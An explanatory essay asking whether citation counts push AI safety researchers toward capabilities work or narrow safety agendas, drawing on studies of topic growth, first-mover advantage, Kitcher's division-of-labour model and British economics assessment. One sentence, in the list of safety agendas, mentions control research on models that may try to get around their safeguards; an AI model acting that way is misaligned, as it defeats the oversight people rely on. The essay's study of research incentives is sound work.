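# Do citation counts steer AI safety researchers toward capabilities topics?

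## The claim and the steps it depends on

Universities and funders often judge researchers partly by their citation counts, the number of times later papers refer to their work. Papers in fast-growing topics tend to collect more citations, so this practice may reward researchers for moving to whatever topic is growing. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, citations might draw people away from safety and toward work that makes AI systems more capable. They might also leave the field with fewer approaches to its own problems. No study appears to have tested this whole sequence, though there is evidence on several of its steps.

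### Citations as a measure of researchers

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. Authors cite to credit an idea, give background, support a claim, and sometimes point out a mistake. The Science Citation Index appeared in 1964 and made citations easy to count. Its early promoters presented citation indexing as a way to find literature, and only later as a way to judge it. Meho reports in *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* that by the mid-2000s many governments, funding agencies and tenure committees used citation data, partly because they did not want to rely on peer review and publication counts alone. Some made it a formal requirement. Bartoli and Medvet (2013), in *Citation Counts and Evaluation of Researchers in the Internet Age*, describe an Italian rule under which academics seeking promotion had to pass two of three thresholds: journal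 publications, citations, and a version of the h-index that adjusts for the age of each paper.

The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. If a researcher's five papers have 30, 12, 5, 4 and 1 citations, h is 4, because four papers have at least 4 citations but only three have at least 5. It would still be 4 if the top paper had 300. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005 with hiring, promotion and grants in mind. In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, he suggested that an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university, and about 18 for a full professorship. He also warned that scientists outside the mainstream would not reach the very high values of the leading people in "highly topical areas".

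Raw citation counts mislead across fields and years, because biochemists cite more than mathematicians do and older papers have had longer to accumulate citations. Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year. Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) compares a 2005 paper that has 25 citations, against an average of 40 for its field and year, with a 2010 paper that has 10, against an average of five. The older paper scores 25/40, or about 0.63, while the newer one scores 2. The major citation databases now supply such scores as standard, according to *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach* (2024).

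The effect of normalising citations by field then depends on how narrowly the field is defined. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, point out that one can always go a level down, from information science to the study of citations to empirical papers on citations, treating each difference in citation rates as noise to remove, until no signal is left. They call the choice of level "a normative decision". It matters for topic choice because normalising by discipline leaves a popular topic's advantage intact. Suppose two machine learning papers from the same year have 24 and 6 citations, and each is exactly average for its own topic. Against a machine learning average of 12, they score 2 and 0.5, but against their own topics' averages, both score 1.

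### Capabilities research and AI safety research

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. AI safety research aims mainly to prevent harm from AI systems, but people differ on what it includes. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, covers technical work meant to stop future systems from having large unintended bad effects, and excludes work on deliberate misuse. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, count work against misuse as safety, but put discrimination and privacy under AI ethics, and robustness in narrow systems under another heading. A researcher who moves between these subjects could therefore count as leaving safety under one definition but not the other.

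Safety researchers divide their work into agendas, each with its own problem and methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing and what information it holds. Alignment training adjusts a model's behaviour, often using human judgements of its outputs. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, for instance by having AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Control researchers assume a model may be trying to get around its safeguards and study how to get useful work from it anyway. Evaluations measure what models can do and how they tend to behave, while red-teamers attack models to find weaknesses. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on ideas such as agency and optimisation.

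A project can have a safety aim and still raise capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by being more accurate, better calibrated or more honest, and greater accuracy is a gain in general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend that researchers report a method's effect on ordinary performance alongside its effect on the safety measure. The essay *What just happened?* goes much further and argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance the frontier over the past decade that the distinction between safety and capabilities work lost most of its meaning. That doesn't seem to be enough reason to give up the terms, since a person's main aim still affects which problems they pick. But the overlap does make any count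 of people "leaving safety" depend on judgement.

### Five steps

Bartoli and Medvet warned in 2013 that heavy reliance on citations could reduce the diversity of research topics, because exploratory work outside the mainstream would suffer at evaluation time. Sjögårde and Didegah (2021), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, raised a similar concern after finding that papers in fast-growing topics had more citations. Neither pair was writing about AI safety. The capabilities half of the claim has a separate origin in arguments within the safety community, such as *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, a forum post which holds that incentives favour capabilities work and that the problem is clearer for organisations than for individuals. Put together, the claim has five steps:

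1. The people who evaluate safety researchers use citations.
2. Fast-growing topics bring more citations.
3. Researchers know this and choose their topics accordingly.
4. The topics they move to are capabilities topics.
5. Safety agendas become less diverse as a result.

Written criteria and scoring forms would show whether evaluators use citations. Records of who got the job or grant would be stronger evidence if they showed well-cited candidates beating others whom reviewers rated equally good. Evidence that evaluators select by work tests, interviews and references, with no visible use of citations, would count against this step. University practice is a poor guide to the whole field, since the safety community trains, funds and publishes largely outside academia, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Citations also don't help much in judging beginners, because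 recent papers often have none. In the eight respected computer science venues that Bartoli and Medvet examined, more than 60% of papers had no citations two years after publication.

Testing whether a topic's growth brings its papers more citations requires comparing papers that differ in their topic's growth but are otherwise alike. Quality is the hardest thing to match. If papers in growing topics had no citation advantage over equally good papers in other topics, the overall advantage would come from good work happening to cluster in growing topics. A paper benefits from growth that comes after it, so a researcher who waits until a topic is visibly booming may arrive too late to gain much.

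Whether researchers respond to citation incentives is harder to establish, and the existing evidence is mixed. *Do scientists trace hot topics?* (2013) found that scientists generally do follow hot topics, but they may do so because the problems are interesting or funding is available. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) found that scientists switch topics more often than they used to, yet those who switch more have fewer citations per paper at every career stage. This correlation covers switches of every kind, so it doesn't show that moving to a growing topic fails to bring more citations, but it does make it hard to assume that moving is easily rewarded. The most convincing evidence would be a change in evaluation rules followed by a change in topics among the people subject to the new rules, but not among similar people elsewhere.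 If topics stayed the same after such a change, that would be strong evidence against this step.

Showing that safety researchers move to capabilities topics requires separate evidence, from tracking individual researchers' publications over time. They might instead move to a faster-growing safety topic. Safety research is also growing quickly, so citations could even pull capabilities researchers into safety. The fourth and fifth steps therefore need not both be true. For example, if every safety researcher moved to interpretability, the field's agendas would become less diverse without anyone leaving for capabilities.

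Checking for narrowing requires the shares of researchers and money in each agenda over several years, and some reason to think that citations caused the change. Paper counts give only part of this. Arb Research acknowledges that its review mostly captures work on problems "you can write a paper on already", so it will tend to miss the unusual agendas at issue. Other explanations are also easy to find. One commenter on the LessWrong post *A rocket interpretability analogy* argued that incentives towards capabilities account for only a small fraction of interpretability's popularity. Evidence that evaluators who ignore citations fund the same few agendas would weaken the claim considerably.

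### Changing topic and being selected

A field can also drift toward popular topics without any researcher changing topic. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes how a similar process works for research methods. Methods can undergo natural selection because they vary between laboratories, those that yield more publications help researchers get jobs, and students learn them from their supervisors. In the paper's computer model, false findings spread even though no laboratory cheats, because the laboratories that publish most produce the most successors.

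Their model concerns methods and numbers of papers, but the same reasoning applies to topics if students tend to stay in their supervisors' topics. Suppose half of a field's junior researchers work on a fast-growing topic and half on a slow one, and hiring by citations makes those on the fast-growing topic three times as likely to get a post. Three-quarters of the new professors will then work on that topic. If they train students in the same proportions and the next hiring committees choose the same way, the share rises to nine in ten. This can happen without anyone changing topic or knowing that a topic's growth affects citations.

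This route doesn't depend on the third step, so a survey in which safety researchers sincerely denied chasing citations would not be evidence against it. Aggregate figures rarely distinguish changes in researchers' behaviour from changes in who gets hired. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, who had an average of 12.5 publications at hiring in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Candidates may have learned to publish more, or committees may have increasingly picked those who already did. Distinguishing these explanations requires records that follow individuals, including those who failed to get a post.

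Selection has weak points too. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers, disputes the model's premise that more papers mean less care for each, since researchers can lengthen their publication lists without necessarily lowering quality. A safety researcher might similarly gain citations by co-authoring papers on a popular topic while keeping an unpopular one as their main work. Selection also narrows a field only if the people passed over stop doing the research, and an AI safety researcher rejected by a university may continue at a non-profit.

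### Whether a narrower field is a loss

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the standard argument for keeping several approaches going at once. He argued that choices that are rational for each researcher can be bad for the community. In his example, chemists are trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it. If the structure could only have been found by guesswork, they never find it.

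Kitcher then asks how a community should divide N workers between two methods. In his simpler case, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. He assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed. With p₁ for the better method and p₂ for the other, the community does best to put

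n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

workers on the better one. Say there are 100 workers, the methods have prospects of 0.5 and 0.3, and k is 0.05. The best division is about 55 to 45, and it gives the community a 74% chance of success, against 50% if everyone uses the better method.

Under the same formula, concentration can be the best choice. If k is reduced to 0.005, so that each method responds very slowly to effort, it is best to put all 100 on the better method. A small workforce or a wide gap in prospects has the same effect. Kitcher reaches a similar result for methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If one method would need the entire workforce or more to realise its full prospects, the community should not split. A small field whose agendas each need large teams might therefore lose nothing by narrowing to one agenda, provided it is the right one.

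That proviso matters a lot, because Kitcher assumes that workers know the odds. He defends this as an idealisation, but the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who criticised Kitcher's model with Ryan Muldoon, prefers to assume that scientists start out ignorant. His *Division of Cognitive Labor* project treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists discover only by exploring. AI safety looks more like Weisberg's landscape than Kitcher's model. Its agendas are also not always rivals. If preventing harm turned out to require both good interpretability and good control, success at one would not make up for neglect of the other, and the case for spreading effort would be stronger than Kitcher's.

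Self-interest need not make researchers crowd into one method, and Kitcher thought it could even help spread them out. He imagines a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. As the better method fills up, each person's chance falls, and some switch to the other. With the numbers above, they settle at 66 to 34 and reach a 73% chance of success, nearly as good as the ideal. (In very large communities, this correction can fail where a method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches achieves nothing alone. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head could solve this by moving a whole group.) The correction works because newcomers reduce each person's expected reward. Citations in a growing topic can have the opposite effect, because people who join later cite those who came before them,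 which increases the early entrants' rewards as the topic fills up.

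## A 2022 study of topic growth and citations

The best evidence that growing topics bring more citations comes from Sjögårde and Didegah, who circulated their study in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2022. In all eight disciplines they examined, papers had more citations if their topics grew after publication. That finding is fairly secure, but its implications for a researcher choosing a topic are less clear, because the growth measured in the study happened after researchers had chosen their topics.

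### How the study defined topics and growth

Sjögårde and Didegah used about 30 million publications from 1995 onwards in Web of Science, a large citation database, and the 680 million citation links among them. An algorithm assigned each publication to one of about 118,000 topics, grouping publications that cite one another heavily. They combined the topics into specialties and then disciplines, and picked eight disciplines, two from each of four broad areas of research. They dropped any topic with 15 or fewer papers in either 2013–2015 or 2016–2018, because growth rates are unstable when numbers are that small. That left 94,349 papers from 2015 in 4,533 topics.

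For each paper they counted citations up to March 2021, which gave it at least five full years to collect them. They measured its topic's growth with the ratio

r = (average papers per year, 2016–2018) / (average papers per year, 2013–2015)

A topic that went from 20 papers a year to 30 has a growth ratio of 1.5. A steady topic has a ratio of 1, and a shrinking one has a ratio below 1.

They also controlled for the number of authors, the number of references and the journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. Controlling for the number of authors is useful because *Do scientists trace hot topics?* found that scientists with more collaborators tend to work in hotter fields. Without this control, some of the benefit of a large team could be mistaken for a benefit of topic growth.

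### Why growth should raise citations

The basic mechanism is arithmetic. Suppose a topic produces N papers in one period and rN in the next, and each later paper gives c references to the earlier batch. The later papers give rN × c references in total, shared among N papers, so each earlier paper receives on average

(rN × c) / N = rc

If c is 2, papers in a steady topic get 2 citations each, papers in a topic that doubles get 4, and papers in one that halves get 1. The papers could be equally good in all three topics. N cancels out, so a large topic has no advantage over a small one growing at the same rate.

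Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, worked out a similar relation for journals. They wrote a field's average impact factor as the product of four things: this year's output divided by that of the previous two years, the references per paper, the share of references that go to those two years, and the share of those that go to journals in the database. If output grows at a constant yearly rate g, the first term is

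(1 + g)² / (2 + g)

This is 0.5 for a field that isn't growing and 0.9 for one growing by 50% a year. All else equal, the growing field would have an average impact factor 1.8 times as high. The impact factor would stay at that level and rise further only if growth sped up.

In practice, other factors vary widely. When Althouse and colleagues compared whole fields, growth explained only about 4.5% of the variation in impact factors, while the share of references going to journals in the database explained about 46%. This is a reason not to use growth to explain why, say, biologists have more citations than economists. It is less of a problem for Sjögårde and Didegah, who analysed each discipline separately and so compared papers from fields with roughly similar citing habits. Narrow topics can also grow or shrink much faster than whole disciplines, so growth can have a larger effect on their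 citations.

The simple formula also treats c as fixed, but authors in a fast-growing topic have more new papers to choose from and may give fewer references to older ones. In *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers*, Golosovsky (2019) accounted for this using the age of references. He found that physicists keep the mix of ages in their reference lists fairly stable, with about 8–10% of references going to papers from the previous year and a similar share to papers from the year before that. When a topic is new, few papers on it are available to cite, so authors cite the same early papers repeatedly.

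His formula compares a topic's output in each of the three years after a paper appears with its output in the paper's own year. If a topic has 10 papers in its first year and 40, 80 and 120 in the next three, the ratios for a first-year paper are 4, 8 and 12. For a paper published after output levels off at 120 a year, every ratio is 1, so it gets no boost from growth even though the topic is at its most popular. Golosovsky tested the formula on six physics topics, including string theory and carbon nanotubes, and its predictions closely matched the average early citation rates he measured.

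### The size of the advantage

Many papers get almost no citations and a few get hundreds or thousands, so an ordinary regression on the average would be misleading. Sjögårde and Didegah instead first estimated how topic growth affects a paper's odds of getting more than three citations. Then, among the papers that did, they estimated how citations vary with growth at different points in the distribution, such as the median and the 90th percentile.

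The table gives their figures for each discipline, with shortened versions of the labels their software generated. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of having more than three citations rise when the growth ratio goes up by one.

| Discipline | Papers | Average citations | Average growth ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology and cognition | 14,147 | 19.4 | 1.1 | 3.00 |
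| Plant science | 12,961 | 18.8 | 1.1 | 2.61 |
| Chemistry | 18,356 | 46.2 | 1.6 | 2.41 |
| Education | 8,825 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 2.36 |
| Geology | 13,349 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.14 |
| Infectious disease | 7,888 | 17.2 | 1.2 | 1.88 |
| Computational science | 10,749 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 1.86 |
| Political science | 8,074 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 1.68 |

Sjögårde and Didegah write that a political science paper is "1.68 times more likely" to pass three citations. This confuses odds with probabilities, because 1.68 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. The computational science ratio of 1.86 would raise those odds to 2.79, which is a chance of 2.79/3.79, or about 74%. Multiplying the 60% chance itself by 1.86 would give 112%, which is impossible. Across the eight disciplines, the ratios would raise a 60% chance to between 72%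 and 82%.

A realistic starting chance is 60%, which is roughly what the regression implies for a computational science paper in a steady topic, if the paper has the discipline's average number of authors and references and appears in an average journal. The same paper would have a chance of about 66% in a topic with the discipline's average growth ratio of 1.4.

Among papers with more than three citations, each additional unit of growth ratio was associated with about 2.5 to 13 more citations at the median, depending on the discipline. The association was stronger among more highly cited papers, reaching about 30 citations at the 90th percentile in chemistry. A full unit is a lot of growth, equal to the difference between a topic that stays level and one that doubles its output within three years. For a topic growing by 20%, the same estimates imply about 0.5 to 2.6 more citations at the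 median. For comparison, one extra point of journal impact factor was associated with about three more citations in most disciplines.

Chance can easily hide a difference of that size in any single paper. In Golosovsky's simulations of physics papers over 25 years, a paper with an expected count of 10 citations had a 10% chance of getting fewer than 3 and a 10% chance of getting more than 18. Much of this luck averages out over a career of 40 or 50 papers, so the advantage of a growing topic would show more clearly in a senior researcher's record than in a new graduate's.

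### From an advantage to an incentive

To benefit from the effect deliberately, an author in 2015 would have had to know which topics would be larger in 2016–2018. The author could have observed growth before 2015, but Sjögårde and Didegah didn't test whether that growth predicted later citations. Past growth would be a good guide if growth usually continues for several years, but if topics tend to boom and fade, following it could put a researcher into a topic just as it levels off. Sjögårde and Didegah mention one example of a short boom, research on the h-index. Hirsch's proposal of the index in 2005 set off a rapid rise in papers about it and a short-term increase in their citations, which other researchers called a bubble.

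Causation can also run from citations to growth, when an excellent paper attracts people to its topic. Sjögårde and Didegah accept that this happens with papers that open up new lines of research, and say that high citation counts can then be a fair sign of quality. They think few early papers are like this, and that ordinary papers by early adopters gain citations simply because the topic is expanding. That is plausible, but they had no measure of quality to separate the two groups. Journal impact factor is a weak substitute, since papers in the same journal vary greatly in quality.

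Sjögårde and Didegah's method of building topics may also exaggerate the association. Their algorithm grouped papers using citation links up to March 2021, including the links they later counted as citations. When many new papers cite one paper from 2015, the algorithm is likely to place some of them in that paper's topic, which raises the topic's growth ratio. The average topic in the sample had only about 21 papers from 2015, so one highly cited paper could noticeably change the ratio. They acknowledge that little is known about how well such groupings capture new topics as they form. A firmer test would define the topics using only links that existed in 2015, then see which ones grew.

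A committee that counts citations will credit an early adopter whether the citations came from quality, foresight or luck. Normalising by discipline wouldn't remove the citation advantage, because Sjögårde and Didegah found it among papers from the same discipline and year. But if people can't foresee the advantage, it gives them little guidance about where to move, so it works mainly through selection.

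Sjögårde and Didegah's warning about diversity goes beyond their data, since they didn't follow researchers between topics or measure the spread of research. They also caution that eight disciplines can't represent all of science.

### Early entrants

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, measured how many more citations a field's early papers receive than its later ones. He collected 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a field that had barely existed in physics before the late 1990s. The first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations each, and the second 10% averaged 26. The latest 10% averaged 0.08, though many of those were too new to have been cited much.

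Newman compared these figures with a model in which each new paper chooses its references at random, but favours papers that already have many citations. The chance of choosing a paper is proportional to its existing citations plus a constant a, which gives uncited papers some chance. In a large field, a paper that appeared a fraction t of the way through the sequence of publications should expect

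a (t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1)

citations, where α describes how quickly the number of papers falls off at higher citation counts. For network theory, Newman's best fit was a = 6.38 and α = 2.28.

This helps explain what the growth ratio measures. When the hundredth paper in a topic appears, it is the latest, so t is 1 and the formula gives an expected count of zero. If the topic grows to 200 papers, t falls to 0.5 and the expected count rises to about 5. At 1,000 papers, t is 0.1 and the expected count is about 32. Growth after publication turns a recent paper into an early one. Newman concluded, cynically, that an ambitious scientist would do better with a modest paper in "next year's hottest field" than with an outstanding one in this year's.

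Early papers might also be better, or about more important subjects. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) partly addresses this by pairing similar physics papers, and finds that the earlier paper in a pair tends to have more citations. But two papers on similar subjects can still differ in quality.

Newman found no first-mover effect in research on adult neural stem cells, where citations rose only in proportion to a paper's age. He thought this was because the topic belonged to a larger, established literature on neural stem cells, so its first papers were never the only ones available to cite. The same could be true of an AI safety topic whose researchers mostly cite general machine learning, since its early papers would compete with that literature for citations from the start.

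### What latecomers can gain

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme et al., 2022) followed 72 fields on a large preprint server, each of which had risen to a peak and then declined as a share of the server's papers. It defined the creation stage as the first 2.5% of a field's fitted growth curve and the adoption stage as the stretch from there to 16%. Citations per paper were highest during adoption, so a researcher doesn't need to be among the very first in a field to be well cited. The pattern was similar when the study counted only citations from a paper's first five years, so it isn't just a result of older papers having had longer to collect them.

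By the adoption stage, a field has enough published work for an alert researcher to notice it, so deliberate topic-chasing is more feasible than Newman's figures suggest. But Singh and colleagues identified the stages after each field had peaked, and someone in the middle of a boom can't tell whether 10% or 60% of it has passed. The fields in the sample, such as combinatorics and materials science, are also much broader than Sjögårde and Didegah's topics.

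Researchers who join a topic late still have some chance of success. Golosovsky found that the spread in citation rates among papers from the same stage of a topic was about as large as the average rate, so many late papers did much better than was typical for their year. Newman likewise found that a 2006 paper on networks stood further above papers of similar date than the field's most cited paper did. The 2006 paper had only 63 citations and the most cited paper had 2,623, so a committee comparing totals would overlook the 2006 paper.

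In AI, citations can also arrive quickly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) examined the most-cited fifth of papers in several subfields. In computer vision, the average time these papers took to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. Its authors speculate that follow-up papers on hot topics gain citations only slightly more slowly than breakthroughs. If they are right, joining a hot topic could bring a researcher many citations within the length of a PhD or a fixed-term job. But these figures cover only highly cited papers, and latecomers also have to consider how likely they are to write one.

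Rapid growth seems to make that less likely. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 collections of papers from 1980 to 2019, on subjects ranging from criminology to cryptography. Over time, new papers received more citations in their first two years, and fewer received none. But citations became more concentrated on a small group of papers, and this inequality rose most in the fastest-growing fields. The papers that together received 80% of each year's citations also got older, by almost five years on average.

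To see whether growth alone could cause this, Houssard and colleagues simulated a literature in which 80% of references go to papers that already have citations, in proportion to how many they have. The rest go to uncited papers from the previous two years. Faster growth made citations more unequal and the set of most-cited papers more stable. The references to uncited work were spread across so many new papers that each gained too few to catch up with the most-cited ones. The simulation shows that growth can have this effect, but not how much of the real trend it explains. It also fits a mature field better than a new topic, which has no long-established papers to displace.

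Some of the more pessimistic findings about crowded literatures concern size rather than growth. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* covers 90 million papers in 241 subjects and finds that, in large fields, scholars struggle to get new work read and cited unless it refers to papers that are already famous. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they can't rule out the passage of time as the cause, since fields may settle on a canon as they age. He, Sun and Lu (2023) found in *Research Explosion* that a larger accumulated literature went with fewer five-year citations in 15 of 20 fields, including computer science. Their study has the same problem, because they used the same total for every paper published in a given year, so anything else that changed over the decades could have contributed to the result.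 Neither result contradicts Sjögårde and Didegah, because a small topic can double in size within an enormous literature.

### Researchers who moved to deep learning

Sjögårde and Didegah left out conference papers, whose citations are even more unevenly distributed than those of journal articles. This is a serious gap for AI because machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. The study's computational science results therefore provide little evidence about machine learning, the field from which AI safety draws many of its methods and people.

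Bao, Lu and Li (2025) help fill this gap in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*. They studied 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took over the field soon afterwards. Bao and colleagues tracked these researchers' papers at the two conferences until 2022, ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year, and used software to score how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones.

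Papers ranked higher for citations when their topics had more momentum, meaning that the topic's share of the literature had risen since the previous year. Momentum is closer to what an author can observe than growth over the following three years, although a project usually begins well before its paper appears. From 2013, papers that were more similar to their authors' earlier work also ranked lower. A 10-point increase in similarity, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points. This drop was near zero until 2015 and grew over the following years.

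Only about a fifth of this penalty came from topic popularity, since most of it remained when Bao and colleagues compared papers with others on the same topic from the same year. Researchers who changed direction may have had better ideas, or skills that happened to suit deep learning. In one check of 926 matched pairs of researchers, though, the more persistent member's papers ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

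Researchers who changed direction also tended to publish fewer papers. The same ten points of similarity to earlier work went with about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences. When Bao and colleagues multiplied papers by citation rank, the researchers who stayed closest to their old work scored highest, but those who moved furthest had the best chance of reaching the top 5% or 10% for citations. Whether citation-based evaluation rewards moving or staying therefore depends on the measure. A committee looking for one or two famous papers would favour people who moved, while a measure that also rewards a steady supply of reasonably cited papers, such as the h-index, might favour those who stayed.

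The researchers with the most papers were the least inclined to change topics, which doesn't fit well with the idea that successful researchers simply chase citations. Those whose work was already close to deep learning before 2013 published more afterwards and had less need to change. Many others stopped publishing at the two conferences, but keeping to their old topics didn't predict who would leave. Those who left tended to be junior, with fewer papers and lower citation ranks before the deep learning boom.

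## Economics under national research assessment

It is hard to observe directly whether researchers change topic when evaluators reward citations or journal rank. Economics offers a formal model of that choice and evidence from two countries, Britain and Italy, where national assessments began to grade economists' work. Economists outside the mainstream fared badly in both, but the British figures suggest that most of them continued the same kind of research in other departments.

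### A model of researchers who want citations

Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, imagines a field where each researcher writes one paper, on either a popular or an unpopular topic. The popular topic is the one on which most researchers would do their best work. Researchers know how valuable their paper would be on each topic. Some, called partisans, choose the topic where their paper would be more valuable. The rest, called strategic, choose the topic that will bring them more citations.

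Papers in the model cite only papers on their own topic. If a share M of later researchers work on a topic, a paper of value q on that topic receives an average of M × q citations in each later period. If everyone worked on one topic, citations would match value perfectly. Olszewski set the model up this way so that any distortion would come from researchers' strategies, not flaws in citations as a measure. He also assumed that evaluators can't tell the two topics apart, so they compare everyone's citations directly.

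Real economists do favour their own topics when they cite, though less strictly than this. In *Citation counts*, D'Ippoliti examined all 948 tenured economists in Italy and found that two people working on similar topics were 2.9 times as likely to cite each other, and co-authors were 5.2 times as likely.

Let M be the share of researchers on the popular topic, q₁ the value of someone's paper there, and q₂ the value of their paper on the unpopular topic. A strategic researcher chooses the popular topic when

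M × q₁ > (1 − M) × q₂

Suppose M is 0.75, and a researcher could write a paper worth 2 on the popular topic or 3 on the unpopular one. The paper on the popular topic would earn 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 citations per period, and the other would earn 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The researcher writes the less valuable paper because it earns twice as many citations.

In one of Olszewski's examples, half of researchers are strategic and two-thirds are better suited to the popular topic. With 1,200 researchers, the best division would therefore be 800 to 400. But at that division the popular topic brings twice as many citations for a paper of the same value, so a strategic researcher will stay with the unpopular topic only if their paper there would be more than twice as valuable. Given the spread of ability that Olszewski assumes, 67 of the 200 strategic researchers best suited to the unpopular topic leave it. The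 split is then 867 to 333, the popular topic brings 2.6 times the citations, and another 22 people leave. The numbers settle at 900 to 300, after 100 people have moved. (Researchers in the model foresee all this and go straight to the final split.)

Unlike Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists, these researchers benefit when others join their topic. The popular topic still stops growing, because the partisans never leave the unpopular one and some strategic researchers are so much better at the unpopular topic that they would be cited less if they switched.

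The damage in this example is fairly small. The 100 people who move write papers worth 40% less, on average, than the ones they would otherwise have written, but the field loses only about 3% of its value. (Olszewski's formula gives twice that loss, apparently because it omits the fact that only half of researchers are strategic.) The people who move are mostly those with the least to lose. However, the model adds up the value of separate papers. If the unpopular topic were also insurance against the popular one failing, as in Kitcher's argument, the same 100 departures could do much more damage.

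Olszewski's result also requires papers on popular topics to have longer reference lists. In the model, a topic with three times as many researchers as another brings three times as many citations per paper, even if neither topic is growing. Size would bring no such advantage if every paper gave the same number of references. Olszewski accepts that dividing each citation by the length of the citing paper's reference list would remove the distortion. He leaves it to future research to determine whether papers on trendy topics do have longer lists.

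A later part of his paper, about topics that are expected to grow, is closer to what Sjögårde and Didegah measured. Suppose researchers learn that a new technology will soon produce large datasets on some topic. Those working just before the data arrive have a reason to switch to the topic early, because many later papers could cite them. Their switch gives researchers working before them a reason to switch too. Under some conditions, more papers appear on the topic when researchers first expect the technology than when it arrives.

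More researchers move when their talent transfers easily. Suppose nobody in the example above could write a paper more than twice as good on one topic as on the other. All 200 of the strategic researchers best suited to the unpopular topic would then leave it, instead of 100. But easy transfer also reduces the loss from each move, because the new paper is nearly as good as the one given up. Olszewski shows that the total loss can therefore rise or fall as talent becomes more transferable. In a variation on his example, it rises at first and then falls.

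Evaluators could remove the distortion by comparing citations only within topics, but Olszewski doubts that anyone could classify topics finely enough. Rewarding researchers for the quality of the journals they publish in would also work in the model, because journals there recognise a paper's value whatever its topic. The two sides in British economics disagreed about whether the leading journals judged papers that way.

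### British economics

Heterodox economists work in traditions outside mainstream neoclassical economics, such as Marxian, post-Keynesian and feminist economics. They were already a small minority in Britain when the government began to grade university research in 1986. Grades determined about 16.5% of the main public research funding for universities that year, about half in 1989, and more than 90% from 1992. Later rounds of the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) were held in 1996, 2001 and 2008. Economics departments submitted their staff's publications, a panel of economists rated each department, and the ratings determined how much money its university received.

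In *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, Lee, Pham and Gu (2012) argue that this system reinforced itself. Departments helped nominate panel members through the Royal Economic Society and its committee of department heads. Panel members shared a view of which journals mattered. Departments that published in those journals got better ratings and more money, and hired people who could publish there again. Lee and colleagues classify 28 of the 30 economists who served on the panels as mainstream.

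The journals at issue were 27 "core" titles listed in a 1989 article. Many British economists believed, with some reason, that the panels used this list. The table gives Lee and colleagues' figures for England, which had most British economics departments.

| | 1992 | 2001 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments submitting to the economics panel | 46 | 33 | 28 |
| Share of submissions that were articles in the 27 core journals | 18% | 28% | 39% |
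| Correlation between a department's core-journal share and its rating | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Heterodox share of submissions | 3.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

The 1992 figures for heterodox submissions come from only 21 departments, and the 2008 correlation uses a different formula from the two earlier correlations. Still, departments clearly shifted towards the core journals, and heterodox work almost disappeared from their submissions.

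This could have happened because heterodox economists changed what they worked on, or because they left. Lee and colleagues also counted where they were employed:

| Heterodox economists employed in | 1996–2000 | 2002–03 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics departments with a research rating | 83 | 48 | 33 |
| Other economics departments | 47 | 58 | 45 |
| Outside economics departments | 24 | 48 | 57 |
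| Total | 154 | 154 | 135 |

The number of heterodox economists in research-rated departments fell by 60%. (Lee and colleagues write 70%, which doesn't match their own figures.) But the total fell by only 12%, because the number working outside economics departments more than doubled. Heterodox submissions to the economics panel also fell, from about 73 in 2001 to 27 in 2008, while the total across all panels fell only from 185 to 157. A growing number went to the business and management panel.

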